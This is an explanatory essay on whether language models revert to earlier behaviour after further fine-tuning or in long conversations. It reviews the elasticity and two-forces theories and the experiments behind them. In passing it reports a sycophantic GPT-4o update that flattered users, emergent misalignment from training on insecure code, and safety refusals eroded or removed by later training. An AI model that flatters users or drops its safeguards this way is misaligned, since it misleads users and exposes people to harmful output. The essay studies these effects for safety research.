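# Do language models fall back to their default behaviour after fine-tuning or in long contexts, and how can one tell?

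## What it means for a model to fall back to its default behaviour

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. Its developer first trains it on a very large amount of text, then trains it more narrowly to answer questions, refuse some requests and keep to a certain tone. Other people often change its behaviour after that. A company may train a released model on its own customer letters, or a user may start a conversation by telling the model how to reply.

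These late changes do not always last. Sometimes a model goes back to answering more or less as it did before, which is called reversion. Researchers disagree about how common reversion is and why it happens. The phrase "as it did before" is also ambiguous, because a model passes through several states before it reaches users and behaves differently in each.

### Training changes the weights, a prompt does not

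In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model receives the opening of a document and predicts the next token (a word or part of a word). An optimisation procedure then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that the true next token becomes a little more probable. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) point out in *The Persona Selection Model* that continuing a worked solution to 347 × 28 requires the model to multiply, and that continuing a story about two rival colleagues requires it to represent, to some degree, what each of them wants. This stage produces a base model, which may answer a bare question or may continue with more questions, as if the text were an exam paper.

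Few developers publish what they do at each stage, but Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, released the data and intermediate checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) for a family of models with 7 and 32 billion weights. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens. Midtraining used another 100 billion, chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering, and a third stage used 50 or 100 billion to teach the models to handle long documents. For the larger model, these three stages took about 47 days, and the later training that made it into a reasoning assistant took about nine.

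That later training, called post-training, usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers. Reinforcement learning (RL) follows. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a version in which the model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals rate them, and an update to the weights makes highly rated responses more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. The signals measure, among other things, whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. Ettinger and colleagues add a step between SFT and RL, training the model on pairs of better and worse answers.

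A finished model's output depends on its weights and on the text in its context window, and a prompt changes only the text. The window holds everything the model can refer to while it writes, including its own reply. Anthropic's *Context windows*, a documentation page for the Claude models, compares it to a "working memory" and contrasts it with the training data. The text often begins with a system prompt, a set of instructions from whoever runs the service, which the user normally does not see. Each message and reply is then added. The page gives a capacity of 200,000 tokens, or a million in a test version for some models, and when a conversation nears the limit, the service can replace its earlier parts with a summary. By then, an instruction that the user gave at the start may be a tiny share of what the model reads, or may remain only as a paraphrase.

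Marks and colleagues describe prompting as conditioning in the sense used in probability theory, meaning that the prompt makes some of the model's possible continuations more likely. Researchers once turned base models into rough assistants this way, by placing fourteen sample conversations before the user's question. Prompting leaves the weights unchanged, so its effect ends when the prompt is removed. A change made by training is present in every new conversation, without any added text, until someone trains the model again or restores an older copy.

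In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, made it noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged their anger. Late on the Sunday after the release, OpenAI changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced the problem. The next day it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took around 24 hours.

### Three things "the default" can mean

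The default may mean the base model's behaviour. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) use the word in this sense in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, where they argue that models are "elastic": they tend to return to the distribution of text they learned in pretraining when they are fine-tuned further.

The default may also be the checkpoint from just before the adaptation. In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) edited the weights of five post-trained assistants to shorten their answers or stop them refusing requests, then fine-tuned them to see whether the edit's effect survived. Their tables label the unedited assistant "base", although the term usually means a model that has not been post-trained.

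The default may also be the same model, with the same weights, run without the prompt. This is the natural comparison for instructions and roles that exist only in the context window.

Suppose a company fine-tunes an ordinary assistant to speak as a pirate, then some months later trains it further on tax questions. A customer who asks about a deduction now gets a courteous paragraph with a bulleted list and no pirate speech. The model has fully reverted to the behaviour of the checkpoint from before the pirate training, but not to that of the base model, which might have continued the customer's question as a forum thread.

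Now suppose that the pirate persona came from a system prompt instead of fine-tuning. Eighty messages into the conversation, the same courteous paragraph appears. The model has fallen back to its unprompted behaviour, although its weights have not changed. If the company's fine-tuned pirate model is instead given a system prompt telling it to write like a lawyer, and it stops doing so after an hour, it will go back to talking like a pirate, because fine-tuning has made that its default.

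Whether a model has reverted depends on the choice of reference model, meaning the model, or the unprompted state of the same model, whose behaviour counts as the default. The choice matters because base models and assistants write differently even when they start from identical text. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) compared how base and post-trained versions of the same models continued the same opening passages, and found that post-training moves the output away from ordinary human writing. A model could therefore lose a trained-in personality and still write very differently from its base model.

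In practice, some developers never release the base model. Ettinger and colleagues give the example of Qwen 3 32B, a widely used open model. Outsiders can compare it with an earlier assistant, but not with its base model. Even when a base model is available, it may have been trained on more than raw text. The midtraining data for Olmo 3 included instructions and worked reasoning to prepare the model for post-training. A model that "returns to base" might therefore still behave a good deal like an assistant.

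### Four outcomes, and a number for one of them

Once the reference model is clear, a researcher can disturb the adapted model, for instance by training it on something else, compressing it or holding a long conversation with it, and then examine its outputs. The researcher has to distinguish four possible outcomes.

- **Persistence**: the adapted behaviour is still there. The pirate still talks like a pirate.
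- **Reversion**: the behaviour has moved back toward that of the reference model.
- **Drift to something new**: the behaviour has changed, but not in the direction of the reference model. The pirate now speaks in Shakespearean verse.
- **General damage**: the model has become worse at most things. It loses the thread, repeats itself or gets simple sums wrong, and the pirate talk has gone along with the rest.

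People tend to describe all of these except persistence as the model "losing" its training, but they call for different remedies. The GPT-4o episode was drift to something new, at least compared with the more balanced version users had the week before. OpenAI tentatively traced it to several changes that together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. OpenAI compared only the two released versions, so it remains unclear whether the update also brought the model closer to its base model in this respect.

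For the scale that runs from persistence to reversion there is a simple measure, the retained fraction:

retained fraction = (default score − score after the disturbance) ÷ (default score − adapted score)

The retained fraction is the amount of the original change that remains, divided by the size of that change. In a hypothetical example, a model's answers average 100 tokens by default, 40 after fine-tuning for brevity, and 70 after later training on unrelated material. The retained fraction is (100 − 70) ÷ (100 − 40) = 0.5, so half of the change remains. It would be 1 if the answers had stayed at 40 tokens and 0 if they had returned to 100. It can also be above 1 or below 0. An average of 25 tokens would give 1.25, because the later training would have shortened the answers further, and an average of 112 would give −0.2, because the answers would be slightly longer than the default.

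The result of this formula depends on the choice of reference model. If we use the base model as the default, and it writes 300 tokens in the same invented case, the fraction becomes (300 − 70) ÷ (300 − 40), or about 0.88. By this measure, the model has kept nearly nine tenths of its brevity rather than half, although its answers are the same. Two studies can therefore observe the same behaviour but report very different persistence because they use different reference models.

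Glass and colleagues use the same formula under the name "preservation". Across their five models, answers averaged 107.8 tokens before the edit for brevity, 60.7 after it and 68.6 after SFT, which gives a retained fraction of 0.83. The paper reports 0.73 because it computes the fraction for each model and then takes the mean, and the fractions differed so widely that this mean describes the individual models poorly. SOLAR-10.7B went from 126.5 tokens to 72.1 and then to 128.2, a fraction of −0.03, which is complete reversion. Llama-3-8B went from 129.6 to 76.0 and then to 64.3, a fraction of 1.22. After RL on different data instead of SFT, the edited SOLAR kept 0.96 of the change.

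The measure also has limits that matter for test design. The most obvious is that a broken model that produces 100 tokens of gibberish scores 0, just like one that has gone back to its old answers.

### Where the worry comes from

Researchers suspected that fine-tuning changes a model only superficially before most of the experiments on reversion were done. *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposed the best-known version of this idea, the superficial alignment hypothesis. According to the hypothesis, a model acquires almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and alignment (here, training it to serve users well) teaches it "which subdistribution of formats" to use with them. If so, a small number of examples should be enough to align a model. To test this, the researchers fine-tuned a base model with 65 billion weights on 1,000 prompts and answers, about 750,000 tokens,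 with no RL. Most of the examples came from question-and-answer sites and similar sources, and the researchers wrote many of the others. On 300 test prompts, human judges rated the model's answers equal to or better than those of GPT-4, the leading model of the time, in 43% of cases, and equal to or better than those of OpenAI's DaVinci003, which was trained with RL, in 65%.

The LIMA experiment measured how little training it takes to teach a model a manner of speaking, but not how long that manner lasts. If post-training only selects one manner out of many that the base model already had, a little more training might select another.

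The hypothesis has had a mixed reception. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) objected that the early studies showed only that light methods can achieve part of what full post-training does. Other critics found that performance on many tasks keeps rising through a great deal of post-training, which should not happen if the models already had the full ability. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) attributed much of the disagreement to vague terms and proposed a definition based on the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on a task when the program may use the model's weights. In some cases 151 kilobytes was enough for strong performance, which favours the hypothesis. But getting the best performance out of a purely pretrained model could take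 megabytes or even gigabytes, and post-training cut that by several orders of magnitude, so it clearly does something substantial. Most recently, *Represented but misread* (2026) traced an effect of post-training on how well models judge a text to weights in the early layers, far from the stages that determine an answer's format. What the models represented about the text fitted the hypothesis, but how they used it did not.

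The amount of information needed to specify a change is only indirect evidence of whether the model will revert. A change that takes a few kilobytes to specify could still be very hard to undo, and a few hours of further training could undo a large one. To find out, one has to disturb the model, for example by training it further, and check whether the default behaviour returns.

### Who needs to know

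Developers have the most obvious stake in whether trained behaviour lasts. In *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out the character Anthropic wants for its models, Askell and Carlsmith ask for values that stay "fundamentally stable" across creative writing, technical work and difficult emotional conversations, and that hold up when users apply pressure through role-play. No developer can test every conversation in advance, so developers partly rely on those values persisting in situations they haven't tested. Because they train models in stages, they also rely on the effects of early stages surviving the later ones. In one case that Anthropic reported in May 2026, training on documents about the constitution, and on stories of AIs behaving well, improved a model's conduct, and the improvement lasted through RL. Products also keep changing after release. GPT-4o had five major updates in its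 first year, each with new post-training, and before the April 2025 launch OpenAI had no test in its release process that tracked sycophancy, so an update could change that trait without anyone noticing.

People who fine-tune released models have to worry about whether the behaviour they add will last and whether the safety training they inherited will survive. Glass and colleagues advise checking the behaviour again after any further training, but their results also show that reversion can be desirable. After they edited models to stop refusing harmful requests, ordinary supervised fine-tuning raised the average refusal rate from 6% back up to 61%, even though only about 0.1% of the training data were refusals.

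Users are the least able to check whether a model has fallen back to its default behaviour, because they can't see its weights and usually can't see its system prompt. They may not know that it was given an instruction it could stop following. For example, if an AI tutor has been told to give hints and never solutions, but stops following that instruction late in a long session, the pupil will see only that it has started giving solutions.

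## Theories of why later training pulls a model back

New training could in principle move a model's behaviour in any direction, so a theory of reversion has to explain why it would move back towards an earlier state. Two groups have proposed mathematical explanations. Ji and colleagues, in a paper that won a best-paper award at the computational linguistics conference ACL in 2025, attribute the pull to the sizes of the datasets a model has learned from. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Chen and Dong, 2026) attributes it to the arithmetic of a single step of supervised fine-tuning.

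Ji and colleagues use "rebound" to mean the fast loss of an adapted behaviour once someone trains the model against it, while Huang and colleagues use it for one term in an equation, a term that is present in all supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

### Elasticity: prediction as compression

The elasticity account starts from an old result in information theory: a model that predicts a text well can also be used to compress it, because likely tokens can be given shorter codes. A token with probability p takes −log₂ p bits, so a token with probability 1/2 takes one bit and a token with probability 1/8 takes three. Pretraining and SFT both make the true next token more probable, so both shorten the compressed file. Ji and colleagues measure how well a model fits a dataset by its compression rate, which is the compressed length divided by the original length. A lower rate means a better fit, and the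 same measure works for pretraining text and alignment examples.

The calculation represents a dataset as a tree. It assumes all text consists of two tokens, 0 and 1, so every response is a path that goes left or right at each token and stops at a leaf. Each branch has a weight, the share of the dataset's responses that pass along it, and training amounts to learning these weights. A model of limited size can learn only the top layers of the tree correctly, and a larger model can learn more layers.

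When a model learns from several datasets, the theory sets each branch's weight to the average of its weights in those datasets, with each dataset counted in proportion to its size. If dataset A is nine times as large as dataset B, the average is nine tenths of the branch's weight in A plus one tenth of its weight in B. The rest of the theory depends on this averaging.

Ji and colleagues then define an "inverse alignment" as an operation that brings an aligned model back to within a chosen distance of the original model, using a much smaller dataset than the one that aligned it. They call a model elastic if a simple operation and a small dataset exist that can do this.

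This definition is weaker than the word "elastic" suggests. It requires only that training on some small dataset can return the model to its earlier behaviour, whatever that dataset contains. A model that reverts only when trained on the exact opposite of its alignment data would count as elastic. The definition leaves open whether ordinary further training also makes the model revert, which the main theorem is supposed to settle.

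### The theorem and the springs

The theorem concerns a large pretraining dataset, a small alignment dataset, and an even smaller third dataset, which is the disturbance. If the pretraining dataset is k times the size of the alignment dataset, then as the disturbance grows from nothing, the fit to the alignment data changes about k times as fast as the fit to the pretraining data. In the corrected version of the paper, the alignment fit gets worse while the pretraining fit gets slightly better.

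Earlier copies of the paper by Ji and colleagues contain two errors that were later corrected. Ji and colleagues first defined the "normalized compression rate" as a constant minus the compression rate and wrote that smaller values mean better compression, but under that formula they mean worse compression. The corrected version subtracts the constant from the rate instead. The earlier theorem also had both fits moving in the same direction, while the corrected theorem has them moving in opposite directions.

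For a model pretrained on as much text as Olmo 3, an alignment dataset of 59 million tokens would give k = 100,000. Suppose that a little further training improves the fit to the pretraining text by a millionth of a bit per token, which nobody would notice. By the theorem, the fit to the alignment data worsens by about a tenth of a bit per token. Over an aligned answer of 100 tokens that comes to 10 bits, so the model is now about a thousand times less likely to produce that exact answer. (The millionth of a bit is invented. The theorem fixes the ratio between the two changes but not their size.)

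Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end. Pulling on the pair applies the same force to both, so stretch times stiffness is equal for the two, and the stiffer spring stretches less. In the analogy, stiffness is a dataset's size, and stretch is the change in the KL divergence (a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another) between the model and that dataset. Pretraining is the stiff spring and alignment the soft one.

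The analogy has limits. Two springs in series both get longer, whereas in the corrected theorem one fit improves as the other declines. The paper therefore now applies the comparison only to the absolute sizes of the changes. A stretched spring also stores energy and snaps back when released, but a model's weights stay where they are when training stops.

### How much the theorem proves

The factor k comes from the difference in size between the two datasets. A model fitted to the pretraining and alignment data together has the lowest possible total loss on the two, so a small change to the model leaves that total unchanged to a first approximation. Any rise in loss on one dataset is therefore offset by a fall on the other. Because the alignment dataset has k times fewer tokens, its loss per token changes k times as much, in the opposite direction. This holds for any small change to the model,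 whatever the data look like.

It does not determine which dataset the model will fit less well. Suppose 10% of the responses to harmful requests in the pretraining data are refusals, compared with 90% in the alignment data. If the third dataset contains no refusals, the model refuses a little less often, which worsens its fit to the alignment data, but if the third dataset consists entirely of refusals, that fit improves.

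Ji and colleagues use two assumptions to determine the direction. The first is that the datasets are independent, so how common a response is in one carries no information about how common it is in another. The second is that response frequencies in each dataset follow the same Pareto distribution, in which a few responses make up a large share of the total. But these assumptions give the opposite direction from the one in the corrected theorem. Differentiating the proof's expression for the compression rate shows that, when k is large, a small independent disturbance slightly worsens the fit to the pretraining data and improves the fit to the alignment data.

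This happens because a jointly fitted model nearly copies the distribution of its pretraining data, so it gives too little probability to responses that are rare there but common in the alignment data. Training on unrelated text spreads probability more evenly, which makes those responses a little more likely. For example, let k be 10, and suppose each response's frequency in each dataset is set at random to either 0.5 or 1.5 times the average. Define one unit of disturbance as a third dataset as large as the alignment dataset. The loss on the pretraining data initially rises by 0.0020 nats per unit, while the loss on the alignment data falls by 0.0203. The ratio of the two changes is 10 in size, as the theorem requires, but the signs are reversed.

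The bigger problem is that the theorem describes a model trained on all three datasets at once, while real training is sequential. With the refusal rates above and k = 100,000, the joint model would refuse 10.0008% of harmful requests, against 10% without any alignment data. Alignment would have had almost no effect, so there would be nothing to revert. Real alignment works because the last examples a model sees affect it far more than their share of the training text would suggest. A theory of reversion needs to describe how that late influence fades, which a size-weighted average does not do.

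Ji and colleagues name the assumed distribution as the main limitation of their theory, and note that they have not tested elasticity across the whole course of pretraining and alignment. The theorem gives a reason to expect that a disturbance too small to affect general text prediction could still have a large effect on alignment. But it does not imply that ordinary fine-tuning pushes a model back toward its pretraining, so that claim needs experimental evidence.

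### Two forces in one training step

Huang and colleagues calculate how one step of SFT changes an alignment score S, without considering dataset sizes. S is the probability that the model's answer to a randomly drawn test prompt belongs to an "aligned" set. Despite the name, the set can contain any kind of answer a judge can recognise, such as safe answers, cheerful film reviews or harmful advice.

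The simplest case is a model that answers a single prompt with a single token. The prediction error for each token is the difference between the model's probability for it and its frequency in the new training data. Each SFT step lowers the raw scores of tokens the model overuses and raises the scores of those it underuses.

Some tokens count as aligned and the others do not. Let A be the model's distribution over tokens when its answer is aligned, and N its distribution when the answer is not. Let π be the model's overall distribution, and p the distribution in the new data. Then, to a first approximation,

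change in S = learning rate × S × (1 − S) × (A − N) · (p − π)

where the dot means multiplying the two lists token by token and adding up the results. The last part of the formula splits in two:

driving force = (A − N) · p

rebound force = −(A − N) · π = −S × ΣA² + (1 − S) × ΣN²

The driving force measures how much more the new data resemble the model's aligned answers than its non-aligned ones. The rebound force depends only on the model's current behaviour. ΣA² is the sum of the squared probabilities in A, which is the chance that two aligned answers, drawn separately, use the same token. It is 1 if the model always uses the same token and 0.1 if it is equally likely to use any of ten. Huang and colleagues call a distribution narrow when this sum is high.

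If a model gives aligned answers 90% of the time and its non-aligned answers are spread evenly over ten tokens, the rebound force depends on how varied the aligned answers are. If they always open with the same token, such as the first word of a stock refusal, the force is −0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = −0.89. If they are also spread evenly over ten tokens, the force is −0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = −0.08. The pull away from aligned answers is about eleven times as strong in the first case, even though the model gives them equally often in both.

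What happens to the score depends on the sum of the two forces, and therefore also on the new data.

| New training data | Sum of forces, one aligned opening | Sum of forces, ten aligned openings |
|---|---|---|
| Only non-aligned answers | −0.99 | −0.18 |
| The model's own current answers | 0 | 0 |
| Only aligned answers | +0.11 | +0.02 |

(The non-aligned and aligned training answers have the same mix of tokens as the model's own. To get the change in S, multiply by the learning rate and by S × (1 − S), which is 0.09 here.)

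When the new data are the model's own answers, the driving force in the first column is +0.89, which exactly cancels the rebound force. They must cancel because data with the same distribution as the model's output leave no prediction error. A small sample of the model's answers would still shift its weights randomly, but the average first-order change is zero.

The rebound force is the part of the prediction error that lowers the probability of whatever the model currently does, and it matters only to the extent that the new data fail to restore that probability. The formula doesn't refer to the pretrained model, so the force is not a spontaneous return to pretraining. It changes sign when aligned answers make up about 9% of the total in the example with one aligned opening, and 50% in the example with ten openings. Neither figure depends on how the model behaved after pretraining. The force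 also doesn't depend on whether a behaviour is good. If fine-tuning had made the model give harmful advice 90% of the time, the same force would act against the harmful advice.

Under the elasticity account, too, adding the third dataset does not change the average if that dataset has the same distribution as the joint model's output.

### From one token to a real model

The worked example assumes that an error on one token changes only that token's score. In a real network, training on one prompt also changes the answers to others. Huang and colleagues represent this with a kernel, a table of how strongly an error at one point in one text affects the scores at a point in another. The worked example corresponds to the identity kernel, which has ones for matching tokens and zeros elsewhere. For longer answers, they add up the effects at every position, weighting each by the probability that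 the model produces the same words up to that position.

Huang and colleagues assume that the kernel's relative structure stays roughly stable during fine-tuning. Earlier work supports this for short SFT runs, but they do not apply the assumption to pretraining, and they leave open whether it holds at industrial scale. The forces involve too many numbers to measure in a real language model, so they present their experiments as a test of the theory's qualitative predictions. The final equation covers only SFT. Extending it to RL would be useful because the SOLAR model edited for brevity reverted after SFT but hardly at all after RL.

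The split into two forces can mislead when the new training data is unrelated to the behaviour. Huang and colleagues argue that fine-tuning on general instructions produces little driving force on safety and so isolates the rebound force. But in their equation, both forces act on the safety prompts through the same kernel, and the rebound force depends on how the model answers the training prompts. If training prompts about recipes and grammar have little connection to refusals, the rebound force on refusals should also be weak.

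### Where the predictions part

The theories differ on whether a model that has reverted is the same as one that never learned the behaviour. In the elasticity account, the whole distribution of the model's output returns to within a small distance of the original. In the account of Huang and colleagues, probability can also shift among the aligned answers, or among the non-aligned ones, without changing S. For example, a base model might give aligned answers half the time, with ten equally likely openings for each kind of answer. After fine-tuning and reversal, it might again give aligned answers half the time, but start them all with the same word. Its retained fraction, computed from the score, would be 0, yet a trace of the training would remain. In this example, a first step of renewed training on that opening would raise the score 5.5 times as fast as in the base model. Huang and colleagues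 found traces of earlier training in models whose scores had returned to the starting point. They consider this compatible with a pull toward pretraining, but such a pull does not explain it.

Elasticity depends on dataset size, whereas in the two-forces account the amount of past training matters only through the distribution it has left behind. When Ji and colleagues trained models against their alignment, those with more pretraining lost it faster at first, which they regard as support for the theorem. The support is weaker than it seems, because the theorem can hold even when more pretraining makes alignment more stable. If the pretraining dataset doubles and the other two datasets stay the same, the joint model's fit to the alignment data moves about half as far under the disturbance, and its fit to the pretraining data about a quarter as far. The ratio between the two changes doubles,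 as the theorem requires.

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) test the effect of size more cleanly in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, although they designed their study to extend the elasticity account to single training examples. They fine-tuned aligned models on different selections of 3,000 examples from the same 15,000 harmless instructions. One selection had the largest gradients, meaning each example called for a large change to the weights, and another had gradients near the median. Qwen-2.5-7B ended closer to its pretrained version with the large-gradient selection than with the median one (a KL divergence of 0.14 against 0.18), and further from its aligned starting point (0.25 against 0.17). Attacks succeeded 2.1% of the time before fine-tuning, 18.4% after fine-tuning on the large-gradient selection, and 5.8% after fine-tuning on the median selection.

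All the datasets in that comparison had the same k and the same size of disturbance, so size cannot explain the difference, but prediction error might. The large-gradient examples were mostly tasks with very short answers, where the aligned model would have written at length. Bach and colleagues also looked for signs that these gradients point from the aligned weights back toward the pretrained ones. They found modest correlations in the last layer and none in the middle layers, and they call this evidence preliminary.

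Both groups expect a more thoroughly aligned model to lose its alignment faster under opposing training, but this does not follow directly from either set of equations. More alignment data lowers k, which should reduce the imbalance between the two fits. The rebound force grows as S rises, but the factor S × (1 − S) shrinks. In the example with one aligned opening, a first step on non-aligned answers lowers the score by 0.138 times the learning rate when S is 50%, 0.089 times when S is 90%, and 0.011 times when S is 99%. A steep fall from a very high score would therefore have to come from later steps or from something outside the one-token example.

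The elasticity theorem assigns every dataset the same Pareto distribution, so it doesn't account for differences in diversity. Huang and colleagues consider diversity decisive, as the example with one opening and ten openings illustrates. On their account, if two alignment datasets are the same size, alignment should last longer with the one that words its refusals in many ways than with the one that repeats a single refusal. In their experiments, models trained on narrower sets of safe answers lost safety faster, and they advise developers to align models with varied data.

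The theories also differ on whether the content of the new data matters. The elasticity theorem assumes independence, so only the amount of new data counts. In the other account, the kernel links prompts that affect the same parts of the model, so fine-tuning on data similar to the alignment data should have more effect than fine-tuning on dissimilar data. *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (2026) reports that safety weakened more when the later training data resembled the original alignment data, which fits this prediction. Low similarity reduced a score for harmful output by up to 10.33%. The kernel can explain why similar data have a larger effect, but that effect could be helpful or harmful, depending on the answers in the data.

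## Experiments that train against the adapted behaviour

The most direct way to look for a pull toward the default is to train a behaviour into a model and then train the model on the opposite. If there is such a pull, the model should lose the behaviour more easily than it gained it. Ji and colleagues tested this with two kinds of experiment in 2024, mostly on models with 0.5 billion to 13 billion weights, which is small by current standards. Huang and colleagues used a more controlled design in 2026, on models of similar size.

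### Is going back easier than going forward?

Ji and colleagues call a model's tendency to keep its original distribution "resistance". To test for it, they split a fine-tuning dataset into three equal parts, trained a base model on them in order and saved a checkpoint after each part. Each checkpoint then answered prompts that were not in the training data. The researchers trained the first checkpoint on the second one's answers, as a step forward, and the second on the first one's answers, as a step back. They compared the training loss in the two directions, which is lower when the model gives the target text a higher probability.

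The loss was lower going back in all 27 comparisons, which covered three base models, three datasets and three pairs of checkpoints. For Llama2-7B on Alpaca, a dataset of general instructions, it was 0.1589 going back and 0.2018 going forward. In the other comparisons, the gap ranged from 0.0002 to 0.0961, and the paper gives no error estimates. The comparisons share checkpoints, so they are not 27 independent tests, but a result this consistent is unlikely to be due to chance.

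The meaning of the lower loss going back is less clear. The loss on a text is the text's own unpredictability plus the model's distance from whatever wrote it, and only the distance is relevant to whether going back is easier. Suppose the first checkpoint's answers have an unpredictability of 0.14 per token and the second's 0.18, and that each checkpoint is 0.02 away from the other. The loss would then be 0.16 going back and 0.20 going forward, close to the real figures for Llama2-7B, even though the distance is the same both ways.

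The published losses allow a rough check of whether predictability alone explains the gaps between checkpoints. If it did, the gap between the first and second checkpoints and the gap between the second and third would add up to the gap between the first and third. For Llama2-7B on Alpaca, the sum is 0.0619 and the measured gap is 0.0680. Two other combinations of model and dataset also agree to within about 15%. In the remaining six, the sum and the measured gap differ by a factor of more than two, and the sum is sometimes larger and sometimes smaller. So either something else contributes, or the noise is about as large as the effect. Subtracting each checkpoint's loss on its own answers would remove the difference in predictability.

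The checkpoint to which the model "returns" has already had a third of the fine-tuning, so even a clean result would show a return only part of the way to the base model.

### From positive reviews to negative ones

In the rebound experiment, Ji and colleagues first trained Llama2-7B and Gemma-2B on 1,000, 2,000, 5,000 or 10,000 examples of one behaviour, then on between 100 and 2,000 examples of its opposite. One version used positive and then negative film reviews. To test the model, they gave it the first two to eight tokens of a review to continue and used a classifier to label the result as positive or not. The other version used safe and then unsafe answers, and a separate model scored how safe the replies were.

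Models with more positive training started with higher scores, but their scores fell faster once the negative training began and ended lower. The scores dropped steeply at first, then levelled off. Ji and colleagues attribute the steep drop to rebound, because the model is still far from its pretrained distribution, and the levelling off to resistance, because by then the model is close to that distribution.

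The flat part may have a simpler explanation. A model that already writes negative reviews has little left to learn from more of them, so its score would level off even without a pull toward pretraining. If there is such a pull, the slowdown should come near the base model's score, whereas ordinary learning should slow near the score of the negative reviews it is trained on.

The most heavily trained models ended lowest, which is also hard to explain with the elasticity account. A pull toward a shared default should bring all the models to about the same level, not leave the ones that started highest below the rest. Part of the reason may be that ten thousand positive reviews teach a model to write film reviews as well as to be cheerful, so when it is then trained on negative reviews, it mainly has to learn their sentiment.

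Ji and colleagues then varied the model. Among Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion weights, the larger models' scores fell faster at first and more slowly later. The same pattern appeared with longer pretraining in TinyLlama, a small open model, at checkpoints taken after 2.0, 2.5 and 3.0 trillion tokens. Checkpoints from 0.1 to 1.0 trillion tokens gave the same ordering on film reviews, as did the Qwen models when the negative reviews came first and the positive ones second. The trends also held when the researchers replaced SFT in the second stage with direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. A single test on a 72-billion-weight Qwen model also showed the effect.

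These checks make it unlikely that the pattern depends on one training method or on negative sentiment being a model's natural state. They do not rule out that larger and longer-pretrained models learn more from each example, whatever it contains. One could test this by training the same models on the negative reviews alone, with no positive stage, and seeing whether the larger ones still change faster.

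### Good and bad behaviour both go quickly

Huang and colleagues used the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-8B. Before the experiments, they lightly trained each model on Alpaca so that it could follow instructions. A return to their "baseline" is therefore a return to the behaviour of a lightly trained assistant rather than that of the raw pretrained model.

Each experiment had a forward stage and a reverse stage, with 8,192 examples available for each. In the safety version, the forward stage used safe answers that another model wrote to harmful requests, and the reverse stage used unsafe ones. An automatic judge estimated the share of safe replies on 1,000 prompts. The researchers repeated every run with three random seeds, which changed the order and selection of the data. They left Qwen3-8B out of the safety version because its released base model already shows the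 effects of safety training.

The models returned rapidly to the baseline, however long the forward stage had lasted. This only partly matches the finding of Ji and colleagues that more forward training led to a faster and deeper fall. The studies count training differently, one in examples and the other in steps. A behaviour may also reach its ceiling early in the forward stage, so that later steps add little for the reverse stage to undo. In both studies, extra training of the same kind gave no visible protection against opposing data.

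Huang and colleagues found that bad behaviour was equally easy to remove. They studied emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow bad examples, such as insecure code or harmful advice, makes a model misbehave on unrelated questions too. They trained models on harmful advice, then on correct advice, and measured misbehaviour on 44 prompts. A few training steps on correct advice removed most of the misbehaviour.

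OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) had already reported a similar result for a model trained on insecure code. Training on a small number of correct answers suppressed the broad misbehaviour, even when those answers came from a different domain than the bad examples. This is more suggestive of a return to default behaviour than the same-domain result, since correct answers about another subject do not directly contradict bad code. The model may have returned readily to its default, or the bad code may have taught it a general tendency to give bad answers, which good answers on any subject would counteract. The paper warns that the finding applies to this type of misalignment, not to misaligned behaviour in general.

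Further training easily removed the misbehaviour that models had been trained to show, which counts against the common idea that safety is a thin layer over a harmful core. In these experiments, whatever behaviour was trained last was easy to displace. But this does not show that a model tends to return to its default, because training on data that teach the opposite behaviour would change any model.

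Suppose a base model writes positive reviews 50% of the time, and training raises this to 90%. If the model is then trained only on negative reviews, the rate will fall towards 0% and pass 50% on the way, where a plot would look like a return to the default. Huang and colleagues needed reversed models whose scores matched the baseline for a later experiment, and they had to search the reverse stage step by step to find them. They would hardly have needed to search if the scores had settled at the baseline.

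Speed is also weak evidence without a comparison. If a model were really attracted to its default, it would move toward it more easily than it would move the same distance in another direction. Suppose a model writes 70% positive reviews and its default is 50%. One could train one copy on a more negative mix and another on a more positive mix, with both mixes equally far from the model's current output. If the copy heading toward 50% consistently moved faster, that would be evidence of attraction. The resistance test of Ji and colleagues comes closest to this design because it compares two directions between the same checkpoints. The doubt about its loss measure therefore matters a great deal.

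### Varied refusals last longer

On the theory of Huang and colleagues, a behaviour should be easier to reverse if the model always expresses it in the same way. To test this, they trained Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B to respond safely to one set of harmful requests, using four versions of the answers:

- one fixed sentence of refusal for every request;
- a sentence drawn at random from ten similar refusals;
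- safe replies written individually by another model;
- those same replies rewritten in ten styles, such as witty, poetic and technical.

The ten stock refusals are more varied than they look. If they are equally common, two drawn at random begin with the same word only 26% of the time, whereas the fixed sentence always begins the same way.

The more varied answers produced higher safety scores in the forward stage. In the reverse stage, models that had learned narrower sets of answers lost safety faster, even when the comparison started from equal scores. Without equal starting scores, a model could seem to lose safety faster just because it started from a different score.

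The four versions differ in more than variety. A stock refusal is one short sentence, while an individual reply can explain the problem or offer an alternative, so length and content change between the second and third versions. The first two versions (one stock sentence or ten) differ mainly in wording, as do the last two (plain or restyled replies), so comparing within each pair isolates the effect of variety better. Huang and colleagues also tested the models on the requests used in training, so their result is about how long a learned response to familiar requests lasts. Varied training might help more or less with unfamiliar requests.

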